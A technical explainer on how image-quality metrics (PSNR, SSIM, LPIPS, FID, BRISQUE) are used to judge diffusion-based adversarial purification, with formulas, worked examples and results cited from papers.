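# Judging purified images with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and BRISQUE

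## What is image purification, and what makes a purified image useful?

Image purification is the removal of a small, deliberate disturbance, called a perturbation, from an image before a person or a model uses it. The perturbation is usually too faint to notice, but it can make a classifier name the wrong object or an editing program return a ruined picture. A purifier should remove the perturbation, but it also alters the rest of the picture, so papers on purification report image-quality scores as evidence that the output is still useful. Five common scores are PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID and BRISQUE. How strong this evidence is depends on what the purifier did to the image and what the image is for.

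### Perturbation budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one, so researchers set a budget for how much the attacker may change. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) defines the two usual kinds. An L-infinity budget caps the largest change to any single pixel value. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8. A value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may change at once.

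An L2 budget caps the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If every value changes by the full 8/255 that the other limit allows, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. A typical L2 budget of 0.5 forbids that, but it would let a single value change by half its range.

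A budget is a rough stand-in for "too small to matter to a person". Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, built a tool that perturbs artworks to guard them against style imitation. They set its limit in LPIPS, which estimates how different two images look and puts no fixed cap on the change to any one pixel. Over 92% of the 1,156 artists they surveyed found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, report that the perturbations people add to portraits often show up as stripes, even though they stay within a formal bound.

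Some attacks do not fit an additive budget. Blur, a pasted patch or a slight warp can change many pixel values a lot without changing what the picture shows. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *NAPPure* that a pixel budget wide enough to cover such changes may also cover clean images of several different classes, so a purifier can produce an image of the wrong class. On a dataset of traffic signs, conventional purification reached 43.2% accuracy against these attacks, while a purifier that explicitly modelled the blur, patch or warp reached 70.8%.

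### How DiffPure works

The standard purifier is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It relies on a diffusion model, a neural network that has learned to turn random noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first goes part of the way in the other direction. Time runs from 0, where the image is untouched, to 1, where only noise remains, and DiffPure adds noise up to a chosen time t*:

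x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here x_a is the attacked image, ε is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as time increases. The diffusion model then works back from t* to 0 in small steps, each making the image more like the natural images the model was trained on. Finally, DiffPure passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining.

This can work because the added noise is larger than the perturbation at any one pixel but leaves big shapes, which extend over many pixels, legible. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a common noise schedule, under which α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. The noised picture is then the attacked image at 95% strength plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on the −1 to 1 pixel scale that diffusion models generally use. A perturbation of 8/255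 is about 0.06 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large. At t* = 0.5, which Nie and colleagues used for face portraits, only 28% of the attacked image's strength is left, and the diffusion model has to invent much more of the picture.

Two theorems in the DiffPure paper describe the tradeoff. Take the distribution of clean images and the distribution of attacked ones, and add noise to both. The first theorem proves that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, never increases as the noise builds up. More noise therefore makes attacked images harder to tell from clean ones. The second theorem limits the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean original x. With high probability,

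‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ(t*)) − 1) · C_δ + γ(t*) · C_s

where ε_a is the perturbation, γ(t*) grows with t*, and C_δ and C_s are constants. At t* = 0 only the perturbation is left, because the purifier has done nothing. As t* rises, the other two terms rise with it. The bound is loose. For a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1, with the schedule above, the middle term alone exceeds 26, while an 8/255 perturbation is at most about 3.5 long. So the theorem gives the direction of the risk and says little about the damage to a particular picture.

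Researchers measure the accuracy of the purifier and classifier together on clean images (standard accuracy) and on attacked images (robust accuracy). When Nie and colleagues raised t* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.0% and robust accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.4%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied the noise from 30 to 300 steps on a scale of 1,000. Standard accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then dropped, because by then the noise was destroying image content the classifier needed.

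The best t* also varies with the attack and the image, so DiffCAP, a purifier by Fu and colleagues, chooses it separately for each image. It adds noise in small steps and, after each one, computes the image's embedding, a vision model's numerical summary of the image. Once two successive embeddings are nearly the same (a cosine similarity of 0.96), it stops adding noise and starts denoising.

Robust accuracy is only as trustworthy as the attack used to measure it. Lee and Kim tested the same DiffPure purifier on CIFAR-10 in two ways. It scored 74.4% when they computed the attacker's gradients by the original paper's method, and 46.8% when they sent the gradients directly through a shortened copy of the denoising process.

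### Defence and protection

In the first of two settings, purification is a defence. An attacker has perturbed an image to fool a classifier or a vision-language model (a model that responds to images in text), and the model's operator wants it to give the correct answer anyway. In tests by Fu and colleagues, a perturbation budget of only 2/255 cut the caption score of LLaVA, a vision-language model, from 115.5 to 4.0.

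In the other setting, the owner of the image adds the perturbation to stop generative models from editing a portrait or imitating a painting. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, define the owner's aim as finding a perturbation within an L-infinity budget that pushes the model's output as far as possible from its output for the clean photo. The purifier works against the owner by trying to bring the image as close as possible to the clean original. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, call the two parties the artist and the forger. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, call whoever purifies the "attacker", but add that this may be an ordinary user whose software rebuilds the image and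 accidentally erases the protection.

Whether a quality score is good or bad depends on whether the goal is to remove a photo's protection or preserve it. Sun and colleagues compared edits of protected face photos with edits of the clean originals. For one protection, DF-RAP, the average SSIM between the two was 0.51, so the protection was spoiling the edits. JPEG compression and halving the resolution raised SSIM to 0.88. A purifier's developer would count that as success, but the photo's owner would count it as harm. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) aims to protect photos, so it treats higher LPIPS and lower SSIM between edits as signs of stronger protection, the reverse of the usual reading.

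The scores in these examples measure the edited pictures, not the purified images themselves, which can mislead anyone comparing numbers across papers. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that their purifier raised PSNR by 3 to 6 decibels and cut FID by 50 to 70% on downstream edits, so those figures don't measure the fidelity of the purified photo.

### Useful for what?

Whether a purified image is useful depends on the task. For a classifier, the test is whether the image gets the right label, and Nan and colleagues define the goal of purification this way. This test is still hard to pass. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues claimed a record robust accuracy of 44.23% at 4/255 on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, which means more than half of the attacked images still got the wrong label.

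A vision-language model has to produce a correct caption or answer, which may depend on much smaller details. Results from Fu and colleagues show how much assessments of one purifier can differ between tasks. All the attacks below had a budget of 2/255, but the tasks used different images, and classification also used a different model (CLIP, which matches pictures with text).

| Task | Clean image, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, then DiffPure | Clean, then DiffPure |
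|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects (CalTech101, accuracy) | 83.3 | 0.0 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Captioning photos (COCO, CIDEr score) | 115.5 | 4.0 | 108.4 | 106.5 |
| Answering questions about text in photos (TextVQA, accuracy) | 37.1 | 0.5 | 22.0 | 20.9 |

DiffPure looks nearly perfect on objects and good on captions, but it loses about two fifths of the accuracy on written text. Clean images lost just as much accuracy as attacked ones (last column), so the loss comes from the purifier smearing the lettering, not from any perturbation it left behind. A purifier based on JPEG compression did better on this task, with 27.2%, although it was far worse than DiffPure at classification under attack.

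Purified images can also be used for training. Chen and colleagues consider someone who purifies protected portraits and then trains DreamBooth on them, a method that teaches an image generator a particular person's face from a few photos. The purified portraits are useful for this if the generator can reproduce the face. Usefulness for training also matters with "unlearnable examples", images that their owners have perturbed so that a model learns little from them.

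When the goal is editing, the purified image is only an intermediate product. Zhao and colleagues count a purification as successful if the edit follows the instruction and matches the quality of the same edit on the clean original. Leftover traces of the perturbation matter even if nobody can see them. Sun and colleagues found that simply shrinking an image defeats most protections, but what remains of the perturbation can still degrade the edit.

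Lastly, a person may have to find the picture acceptable. Hönig and colleagues measured style imitation by human judgement alone, because earlier work had found automated metrics unreliable for it. They showed crowd workers pairs of generated pictures, one from a model trained on purified art and one from a model trained on unprotected art, and asked separately which looked better and which captured the artist's style. The workers did not judge the purified art itself. Whether people would accept that art is closer to what Shan and colleagues asked artists about Glaze's perturbed images.

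### What the five metrics compare

None of the five metrics takes a task as an input. They differ in what they set side by side.

| Metric | Full name | What it compares | Usual "good" direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | An image with its clean original | Higher |
| SSIM | Structural similarity index | An image with its clean original | Higher |
| LPIPS | Learned perceptual image patch similarity | An image with its clean original | Lower |
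| BRISQUE | Blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator | One image with statistics learned beforehand | Lower |
| FID | Fréchet inception distance | One set of images with another set | Lower |

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference metrics that measure fidelity, the closeness of a purified image to its own original. They can only be used in experiments where the clean original is available, because a person who purifies a downloaded photo does not have it. BRISQUE is a no-reference metric, so it can score that photo on its own. FID is a distributional metric that describes a collection of images, so it needs many of them and cannot identify a single bad one. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* omits FID because a set of 100 images is too small for a meaningful score, whereas Sun and colleagues report it on 100 faces.

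### Gone, intact, natural

Papers often use one number to judge whether the perturbation is gone, whether the content is intact and whether the image looks natural, though these are separate questions. PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS help assess the content, while FID and BRISQUE help assess naturalness. To check that the perturbation is gone, researchers have to run the model it was designed to mislead. When purification is used as a defence, they also have to attack the purifier and model together.

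Lee and Kim show that purification can preserve an image's content and still leave the classifier vulnerable to attack. They tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier that can steer its output to stay similar to the image it received. Without steering, it had 87.7% standard and 38.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Steering by SSIM raised standard accuracy to 93.8%, so the content was better preserved, but robust accuracy fell to 6.9%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. This is probably because the image GDMP received contains the perturbation, and an output that stays close to that image keeps some of it. The problem didn't show up under a weaker attack, where robust accuracy was about 74 to 76% with or without steering.

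In the opposite failure, the purified image shows the wrong thing, though it could look perfectly natural and contain no trace of the attack. Nguyen and colleagues call this purification error. After heavy noising, the diffusion model may return the image to a different class from the one it started in. DiffPure's first theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns whole distributions and does not guarantee that any given image returns to its own class.

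Purification can also spoil the look of a picture while leaving its subject recognisable. One method for removing Glaze's perturbations compresses the artwork as a JPEG and then enlarges it with an upscaling model. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts instead of removing them. They replaced the compression with a little Gaussian noise, which was included in the upscaler's training data, and the visible artefacts disappeared.

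## What do PSNR and SSIM measure, and why can an attacked image outscore a purified one?

PSNR and SSIM both compare an image with its clean original, position by position. PSNR depends only on how large the differences in pixel values are. SSIM also depends on the detail around each difference, so the same error usually lowers the score more on a plain wall than on grass. An attacked image starts with an advantage on PSNR, and often on SSIM, because the attacker had to keep every change small, while the purifier has no such limit.

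### From squared error to decibels

PSNR is a rescaled version of the mean squared error (MSE). Take the clean original x and the image under test y, each with N colour values. Subtract one from the other value by value, square the differences and average them:

MSE = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR sets this average against the square of L, the width of the range that pixel values can cover, on a logarithmic scale:

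PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(L² / MSE)

L is 255 for ordinary image files. PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher score means a closer match. If every value is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is 28.1 dB. Halving every error adds about 6 dB, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. Diffusion models use a scale from −1 to 1, so L should be 2, and setting it to 1 gives a score 6 dB too low.

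PSNR is based on squared errors, so one value that is off by 80 counts as much as a hundred values that are off by 8. It doesn't depend on where the errors fall, so a smudge over a face gives the same PSNR as the same smudge over a patch of sky.

### The floor under an attacked image

An L-infinity budget guarantees the attacked image a minimum PSNR. At 8/255, no squared difference is larger than 8² = 64, so the MSE is at most 64:

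PSNR ≥ 10 · log₁₀(255² / 64) = 20 · log₁₀(255 / 8) ≈ 30.1 dB

The lowest possible PSNR is about 36.1 dB at 4/255 and about 42.1 dB at 2/255, for every image and every attack that stays within the budget. Most attacked images score higher because an attack rarely changes every value by the full amount. For example, random noise spread evenly between −8 and 8 has a mean square of 64/3, which gives 34.8 dB.

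An L2 budget also sets a floor, but this one depends on the size of the image. If the change has length d, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the MSE is d²/N and

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(√N / d)

A budget of 0.5 therefore guarantees a PSNR of at least 40.9 dB on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and at least 57.8 dB on a 224 × 224 colour photo.

A purifier has no comparable limit. To beat the attacked image on PSNR, it has to return an image closer to the original, and at common attack budgets the attacked image is already very close. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports an average of 24.11 dB for DiffPure on 1,000 ImageNet photos and 24.13 dB for the paper's own purifier. The paper's accuracy tests use attacks of 4/255, so returning those attacked photos unchanged would have scored at least 36.1 dB. The paper counts the 0.02 dB difference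 between the two purifiers as an improvement, though it means only about half a percent less squared error.

### How SSIM works

Two images with the same MSE can look very different. Wang, Bovik and colleagues designed SSIM to deal with this in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004). They assumed that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, meaning the patterns that neighbouring pixels form, and that a quality score should measure how much of that structure survives.

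SSIM compares the two images one small window at a time. Within a window, μx and μy are the average brightness of the two patches, and σx and σy are their standard deviations, which serve as a measure of contrast. The covariance σxy is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. Three terms compare luminance, contrast and structure:

l = (2μxμy + C₁) / (μx² + μy² + C₁)

c = (2σxσy + C₂) / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

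s = (σxy + C₃) / (σxσy + C₃)

The luminance term l is 1 when the patches are equally bright on average, and the contrast term c is 1 when they have equal contrast. Apart from its constant, the structure term s is the correlation coefficient between the patches, so it is negative when light and dark are swapped. SSIM is the product of the three terms.

The constants keep the fractions stable where a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. Wang and colleagues set C₁ to (0.01 · L)² and C₂ to (0.03 · L)², which come to 6.5 and 58.5 when L is 255, and they call these choices "somewhat arbitrary". C₃ is half of C₂, which lets the contrast and structure terms merge:

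SSIM = [(2μxμy + C₁)(2σxy + C₂)] / [(μx² + μy² + C₁)(σx² + σy² + C₂)]

The SSIM window is 11 pixels square, about a third of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian weights (standard deviation 1.5 pixels) make its centre count most. The window moves across the image pixel by pixel, and the final score is the average over all positions, which is 1 only when the images are identical.

To show what SSIM adds to MSE, Wang and colleagues distorted a photo of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of about 210 (a PSNR of 24.9 dB). The SSIM was 0.990 after brightening or darkening the whole picture, 0.917 after stretching its contrast, 0.775 after adding scattered black and white dots, 0.705 after blurring and 0.695 after JPEG compression. They then fixed the MSE at 2,500 and searched for the images with the highest and lowest SSIM, which were 0.93 and −0.54.

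They also asked people to rate 344 photos compressed with JPEG or JPEG 2000, and SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR by every criterion they used. That is good evidence for SSIM as a measure of compression damage, but the test did not cover adversarial noise or the texture that a diffusion model generates.

### Leftover noise against lost detail

A purifier can fail by leaving noise in the image or by removing detail along with the noise. PSNR can give the two failures the same score, but SSIM distinguishes them. As an example, we can use a textured patch, such as grass, whose pixel values have variance V. We assume its average brightness stays the same and ignore the constants in the SSIM formula.

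Suppose that a purifier smooths the patch by moving every pixel halfway towards the average, which halves the contrast. The squared error is V/4. The new patch has variance V/4, and its covariance with the original is V/2, so

SSIM = 2 · (V/2) / (V + V/4) = 0.80

Now suppose that it keeps all the texture but leaves independent noise with variance V/4. The squared error is V/4 again. This time the variance is 5V/4 and the covariance is V, so

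SSIM = 2V / (V + 5V/4) ≈ 0.89

The PSNR is identical, yet the noisy patch has the higher SSIM. A little algebra shows why. When the two patches have the same average brightness, the MSE within the window equals σx² + σy² − 2σxy, and the formula for SSIM becomes

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σx² + σy² + C₂)

SSIM divides the error by the total variance of the two patches. Noise increases that variance and smoothing reduces it, so an error caused by noise lowers the score less than an equal error caused by smoothing.

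In flat regions the order reverses. A patch of clear sky has almost no variance, so smoothing barely changes it and the patch scores close to 1. Adding noise with variance v lowers the score to C₂ / (v + C₂). If a perturbation raises half the pixels by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, its variance is 64 and the score is 0.48. On a textured patch with a variance of 400, the same perturbation scores about 0.93. The PSNR is 30.1 dB on both patches.

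An attack budget therefore doesn't guarantee a high SSIM as it does a high PSNR, because SSIM depends on how much of the image is flat. A purifier that smooths the whole image may raise SSIM in flat regions such as sky and lower it by as much in textured regions such as grass, so the average over all windows doesn't show either change.

### Criticisms of SSIM

Larkin (2015), in *Structural Similarity Index SSIMplified*, derived the same kind of formula from the sum and difference of the two images, and called the covariance term the mean squared error "in disguise". Larkin accepts that SSIM tracks human ratings fairly well, but argues that the idea of structure adds nothing to the explanation. On this account, SSIM tracks the ratings because busy texture hides noise from a viewer, and dividing the error by local variance imitates that effect.

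*Understanding SSIM* (2020) is more critical of SSIM, citing work by Dosselmann and Yang, who compared it with an MSE computed over the same small windows and found that the two agreed almost perfectly (R² between 0.93 and 1). If that holds for purified images, gains in both PSNR and SSIM are not fully independent evidence.

The same critique lists cases in which SSIM departs from what people see. SSIM is 0.62 between a black image and one with a grey level of 2 out of 255, although the difference is hard to see. The same step in mid-grey scores almost 1. A faint perturbation can therefore lower SSIM far more in a night scene than in a daylight one. SSIM can also miss obvious colour differences, because both images are usually converted to greyscale first. The critique shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99 after that conversion. A purifier could therefore shift the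 colour of a face and barely lower SSIM, provided that the brightness stayed the same.

PSNR and SSIM are too sensitive to position in fine texture. Shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares sideways by one pixel inverts it. The two versions are hard to tell apart, but their SSIM is −0.996 and their PSNR is 0 dB, the lowest possible. Real textures are less extreme, but a purifier that redraws grass with the blades slightly displaced will score lower for the same reason, even if viewers see nothing wrong.

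### Distances before and after purification

Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the assumption that a diffusion purifier moves an attacked image back towards its original. They attacked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images within a budget of 8/255, using projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps that each increase the classifier's error. They then purified the attacked images with t* = 0.1 and measured the distance to the clean originals before and after purification.

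They ran the diffusion model in three ways. DDPM, the standard one, adds noise to the image first and a little more at each denoising step. The reverse-only version skips the initial noising, and DDIM denoises without any random draws. Each table cell gives the score for the attacked image, then the score for the purified one. The PSNR values are approximate because they are converted from average L2 distances using the formula above.

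| Sampling | L2 distance | Largest change to one value (0–1 scale) | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 34.2 → 23.6 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 33.7 → 25.1 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 34.2 → 25.9 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

Purification moved the images further from their originals on every measure. With DDPM, the typical error in a colour value grew from about 5 levels out of 255 to about 17, and the squared error grew elevenfold. The error after purification was nearly the same for three other attacks. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255 and t* = 0.15, the L2 distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7, which lowers PSNR by about 14 dB.

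The distance between purified images and their originals comes mostly from the noise that the purifier adds and then removes imperfectly, and little of it comes from the attack's perturbation. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, the purified images ended up 3.598 from the originals, compared with 3.646 for the attack. Purifying one image repeatedly with fresh noise gave outputs that were, on average, 3.28 from their common centre.

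They also did the reverse, keeping the purifier's noise fixed and varying a small perturbation of the image. The perturbed copies lay 1.00 from their centre before purification and 0.24 afterwards, so the purifier shrank the differences the perturbations had made to about a quarter. But it also moved all the copies much further from the original, and PSNR and SSIM measure the combined result.

DiffPure can improve PSNR, but only on images far more damaged than those the usual attacks produce. With random noise of up to 32/255, purification reduced the distance slightly, from 4.015 to 3.823, which raises PSNR from 22.8 to 23.2 dB. (The paper labels this noise 16/255, but the largest change it records, 0.125, corresponds to 32/255.) At 128/255, the distance fell from 16.1 to 9.3.

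SSIM does not always favour the attacked image, even at 8/255. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.818 for attacked CIFAR-10 images and 0.834 after DiffPure. The first score is far below the 0.965 that Yuezhang and Wei found for attacked images with the same dataset and budget. The two papers used different attack settings and image samples, which may explain part of the gap. The software may also matter, since *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that public implementations of SSIM differ in performance. An SSIM of 0.83 in one paper and 0.80 in another is therefore weak evidence that the first purifier is better.

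### Content kept, perturbation unknown

A high PSNR or SSIM shows that the purifier kept the picture's content and left most of it in place. The cleanest way to measure this is to purify unattacked images, because the purifier then causes every difference. A low score is harder to interpret, because lost lettering and harmlessly redrawn grass can both cause it.

Neither PSNR nor SSIM can show that a purifier has removed the perturbation. Suppose a purifier adds changes of length 3.6 to a CIFAR-10 image, close to what Yuezhang and Wei measured, and leaves the whole perturbation, of length 1.08, in place. Two unrelated changes to 3,072 values are almost at right angles, so their combined length is about √(3.6² + 1.08²) = 3.76. Leaving the perturbation in place would therefore lower PSNR by less than 0.4 dB, whereas switching from DDPM to DDIM changed it by more than 2 dB.

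A purifier can preserve an image well and still protect it poorly, as happened when Lee and Kim steered GDMP towards its input. Of the three samplers, DDIM had the best PSNR and SSIM after purification, but it was the least robust when Yuezhang and Wei attacked each one with its random noise held fixed. *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds* (2024) reports a similar result for DiffBIR, which was built to restore photos with ordinary damage such as blur and noise. When DiffBIR purified CIFAR-10 images, the classifier had 94.20% standard accuracy, so the content it needed was still there, but robust accuracy was only 23.44%.

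## What does LPIPS add, and can it be trusted on attacked images?

LPIPS compares an image with its clean original using features learned by a neural network instead of raw pixel values. It matches human judgments of which of two distorted images is closer to an original more often than PSNR or SSIM does. But a perturbation can distort this network's features just as it can distort a classifier's output, so LPIPS may rise sharply when the picture has hardly changed. An attacked image's score is therefore hard to interpret, and so is any claim that a purifier improved on it.

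### How LPIPS works

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) built LPIPS on networks already trained to classify photos, such as AlexNet and VGG. Each layer of such a network turns an image into a grid, with a list of numbers at every position. Each number belongs to one channel and measures how strongly a particular visual pattern is present there. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges, and later layers to larger ones.

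The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and record the features at five layers.
2. At each grid position, scale the list of features to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, then square the results and add them up.
4. Average over all positions in a layer, and sum over the layers.

In symbols, with l for the layer and p for the position in a grid of Hₗ × Wₗ positions,

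LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) · Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗₚ − ŷₗₚ)‖²

where x̂ and ŷ are the scaled features, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. Identical images score 0. If every weight were 1, each position would contribute 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists. The score therefore depends on the mix of patterns at a position and not on their overall strength. The AlexNet and VGG versions use different features and weights, so their scores are not interchangeable.

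### Fitting the weights to human judgements

To set the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected judgements from online workers in a dataset called BAPPS. For each judgement, a worker saw a 64×64-pixel patch of a photo and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original, typically in about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, small shifts, JPEG compression and the artefacts of 96 neural networks.

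LPIPS training kept the AlexNet network fixed and fitted only one weight for each of its 1,152 channels, using about 151,000 examples with two judgements each. A small extra network predicted the workers' choice from the two LPIPS distances, and training adjusted the weights to make these predictions match the actual choices as closely as possible. No weight could be negative, because a larger difference in a feature should not make two images count as closer. About half ended up at zero.

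The table gives the percentage agreement with individual judgements on new patches. Guessing would score 50, and people score well below 100 because they often disagree with each other.

| Method | Standard distortions | Neural-network distortions | Outputs of real algorithms | Average over all six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance (same ranking as PSNR) | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
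| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| AlexNet features, equal weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| People | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Most of the gain over SSIM comes from the pretrained features, and fitting the weights adds less than one point on average. The column for real algorithms, such as deblurring and enlargement, is the fairest test because LPIPS was fitted to the other two kinds of distortion. LPIPS closes a little over half the gap between SSIM's score and the human score in that column.

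LPIPS may be better than SSIM at detecting when a purifier has smoothed an image. Zhang and colleagues examined image pairs that were far apart according to one network's features but close according to SSIM, and most contained some blur. But the human raters in their study did not judge adversarial perturbations or images from a diffusion model, so LPIPS's measured agreement with those raters may not carry over to purification.

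### LPIPS on purified CIFAR-10 images

Huang and colleagues used SSIM and LPIPS to score four purifiers on CIFAR-10, where the attacked model was a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. REAP is Lee and Kim's purifier. FreqPure keeps the coarse content of the attacked image while it denoises, and MANI-Pure also concentrates the added noise at frequencies where the image is weak.

| Metric | Attacked | DiffPure | REAP | FreqPure | MANI-Pure |
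|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.8180 | 0.8344 | 0.8045 | 0.9176 | 0.9274 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.3907 | 0.2110 | 0.2551 | 0.1217 | 0.1136 |

DiffPure cut LPIPS by 46% but raised SSIM by only 0.016. With REAP, the purified images were much closer to the originals by LPIPS than the attacked images were, but further away by SSIM.

One explanation is that the attack left visible grain, which LPIPS penalises more heavily than SSIM does. Another is that a perturbation designed to disrupt CLIP's features also disrupts the features LPIPS uses. In that case, part of the 0.39 comes from changes in those features that don't correspond to a visible difference, and the purifier is scored as improving the image when it removes a perturbation people couldn't see.

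Results for another version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, are weak evidence of the second effect. The images attacked to fool that model had a slightly better SSIM (0.8204) but a worse LPIPS (0.4403), so LPIPS was responding to something other than the amount of structural damage. After DiffPure, LPIPS was 0.2110 for both models. A direct test would be to add random noise of the same size as the attack to images and measure their LPIPS. If it were far below 0.39, the network's vulnerability would account for much of the gap.

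Image size may partly explain why the attacked images' SSIM is so far below the 0.965 that Yuezhang and Wei measured. Huang and colleagues do not specify the attack or the image size behind their quality scores, but CLIP usually takes images 224 pixels wide, so they may have attacked and scored enlarged copies. An 11-pixel SSIM window would then cover less than two of the original pixels in each direction and be nearly flat, and noise lowers SSIM most in flat areas.

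LPIPS also depends on image size. On a 32 × 32 image, AlexNet's last three layers each shrink to a single grid position, so three of the five LPIPS terms contain no information about where the images differ. The table is useful for ranking these purifiers, but its values should not be compared with LPIPS scores from other papers.

### Changing the score without changing the picture

In *E-LPIPS*, Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed that LPIPS can be low for images that look very different and high for images that look alike. To show the first, they searched with the VGG version and found images about 16 times as far from the original, in L2 distance, as a slightly noisy copy with the same LPIPS. To show the second, they pushed LPIPS as high as possible while allowing only a small L2 change. It reached about three times the average LPIPS between unrelated photos in their dataset,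 although the altered image still looked much like the original.

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), Ghildyal and Liu compared several metrics on BAPPS. They used only cases in which every worker had chosen the same copy as closer to the original, and perturbed that copy to make the metric rank it as further away than the other. One attack took up to 30 small steps and changed no pixel value by more than about 4 levels out of 255. The other changed a single pixel. The table shows how often each attack reversed a correct ranking.

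| Metric | Many-step attack | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

SSIM is also vulnerable, although LPIPS did worse on both attacks. DISTS, a later metric, also uses network features but compares summaries of texture as well as structure. It resisted the many-step attack, so a metric built on a neural network need not be as fragile as LPIPS.

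These attacks targeted the metric, but someone attacking a classifier has no reason to target LPIPS. For purification, it matters how much a perturbation made for one network affects another. Ghildyal and Liu tested this by attacking the AlexNet version of LPIPS for 20 steps and scoring the resulting images with other metrics. The perturbations reversed 35% of correct rankings by the VGG version, 21% by SSIM and 8% by L2 distance. The test used cases where another attack had already fooled LPIPS, so these rates may be higher than usual.

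In LPIPS's favour, Ghildyal and Liu cite a 2020 study by Laidlaw and colleagues, which found that it correlated well with human opinion on adversarial examples. An ordinary attack on a classifier probably distorts LPIPS less than an attack on LPIPS itself, but how much less depends on the attack and the networks involved.

### Hardened versions

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, applies the same random shift, flip, colour change and rescaling to both images before comparing them, then averages the result over many random draws. A perturbation then has to work under all of these changes at once. In their first attack, the images got only 3 times as far from the original as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times. Agreement with people stayed about the same, at 69.2% compared with 68.7% for the VGG version of LPIPS. E-LPIPS takes longer to compute, since they recommend averaging at least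 300 comparisons for a precise score.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) refitted the channel weights of LPIPS on patches that they attacked during training. Changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value pushed ordinary LPIPS above 0.5 on nearly all of their test photos, while R-LPIPS stayed low on the same images. Under attacks of 8/255 on one of the distorted copies, R-LPIPS agreed with 55 to 75% of human judgements, depending on the type of distortion.

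R-LPIPS was not robust in a harder test. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) used a 100-step attack with half the budget (4/255) and perturbed the original instead of a copy, which changes both distances at once. Under this attack, R-LPIPS chose correctly in only 7% of BAPPS cases.

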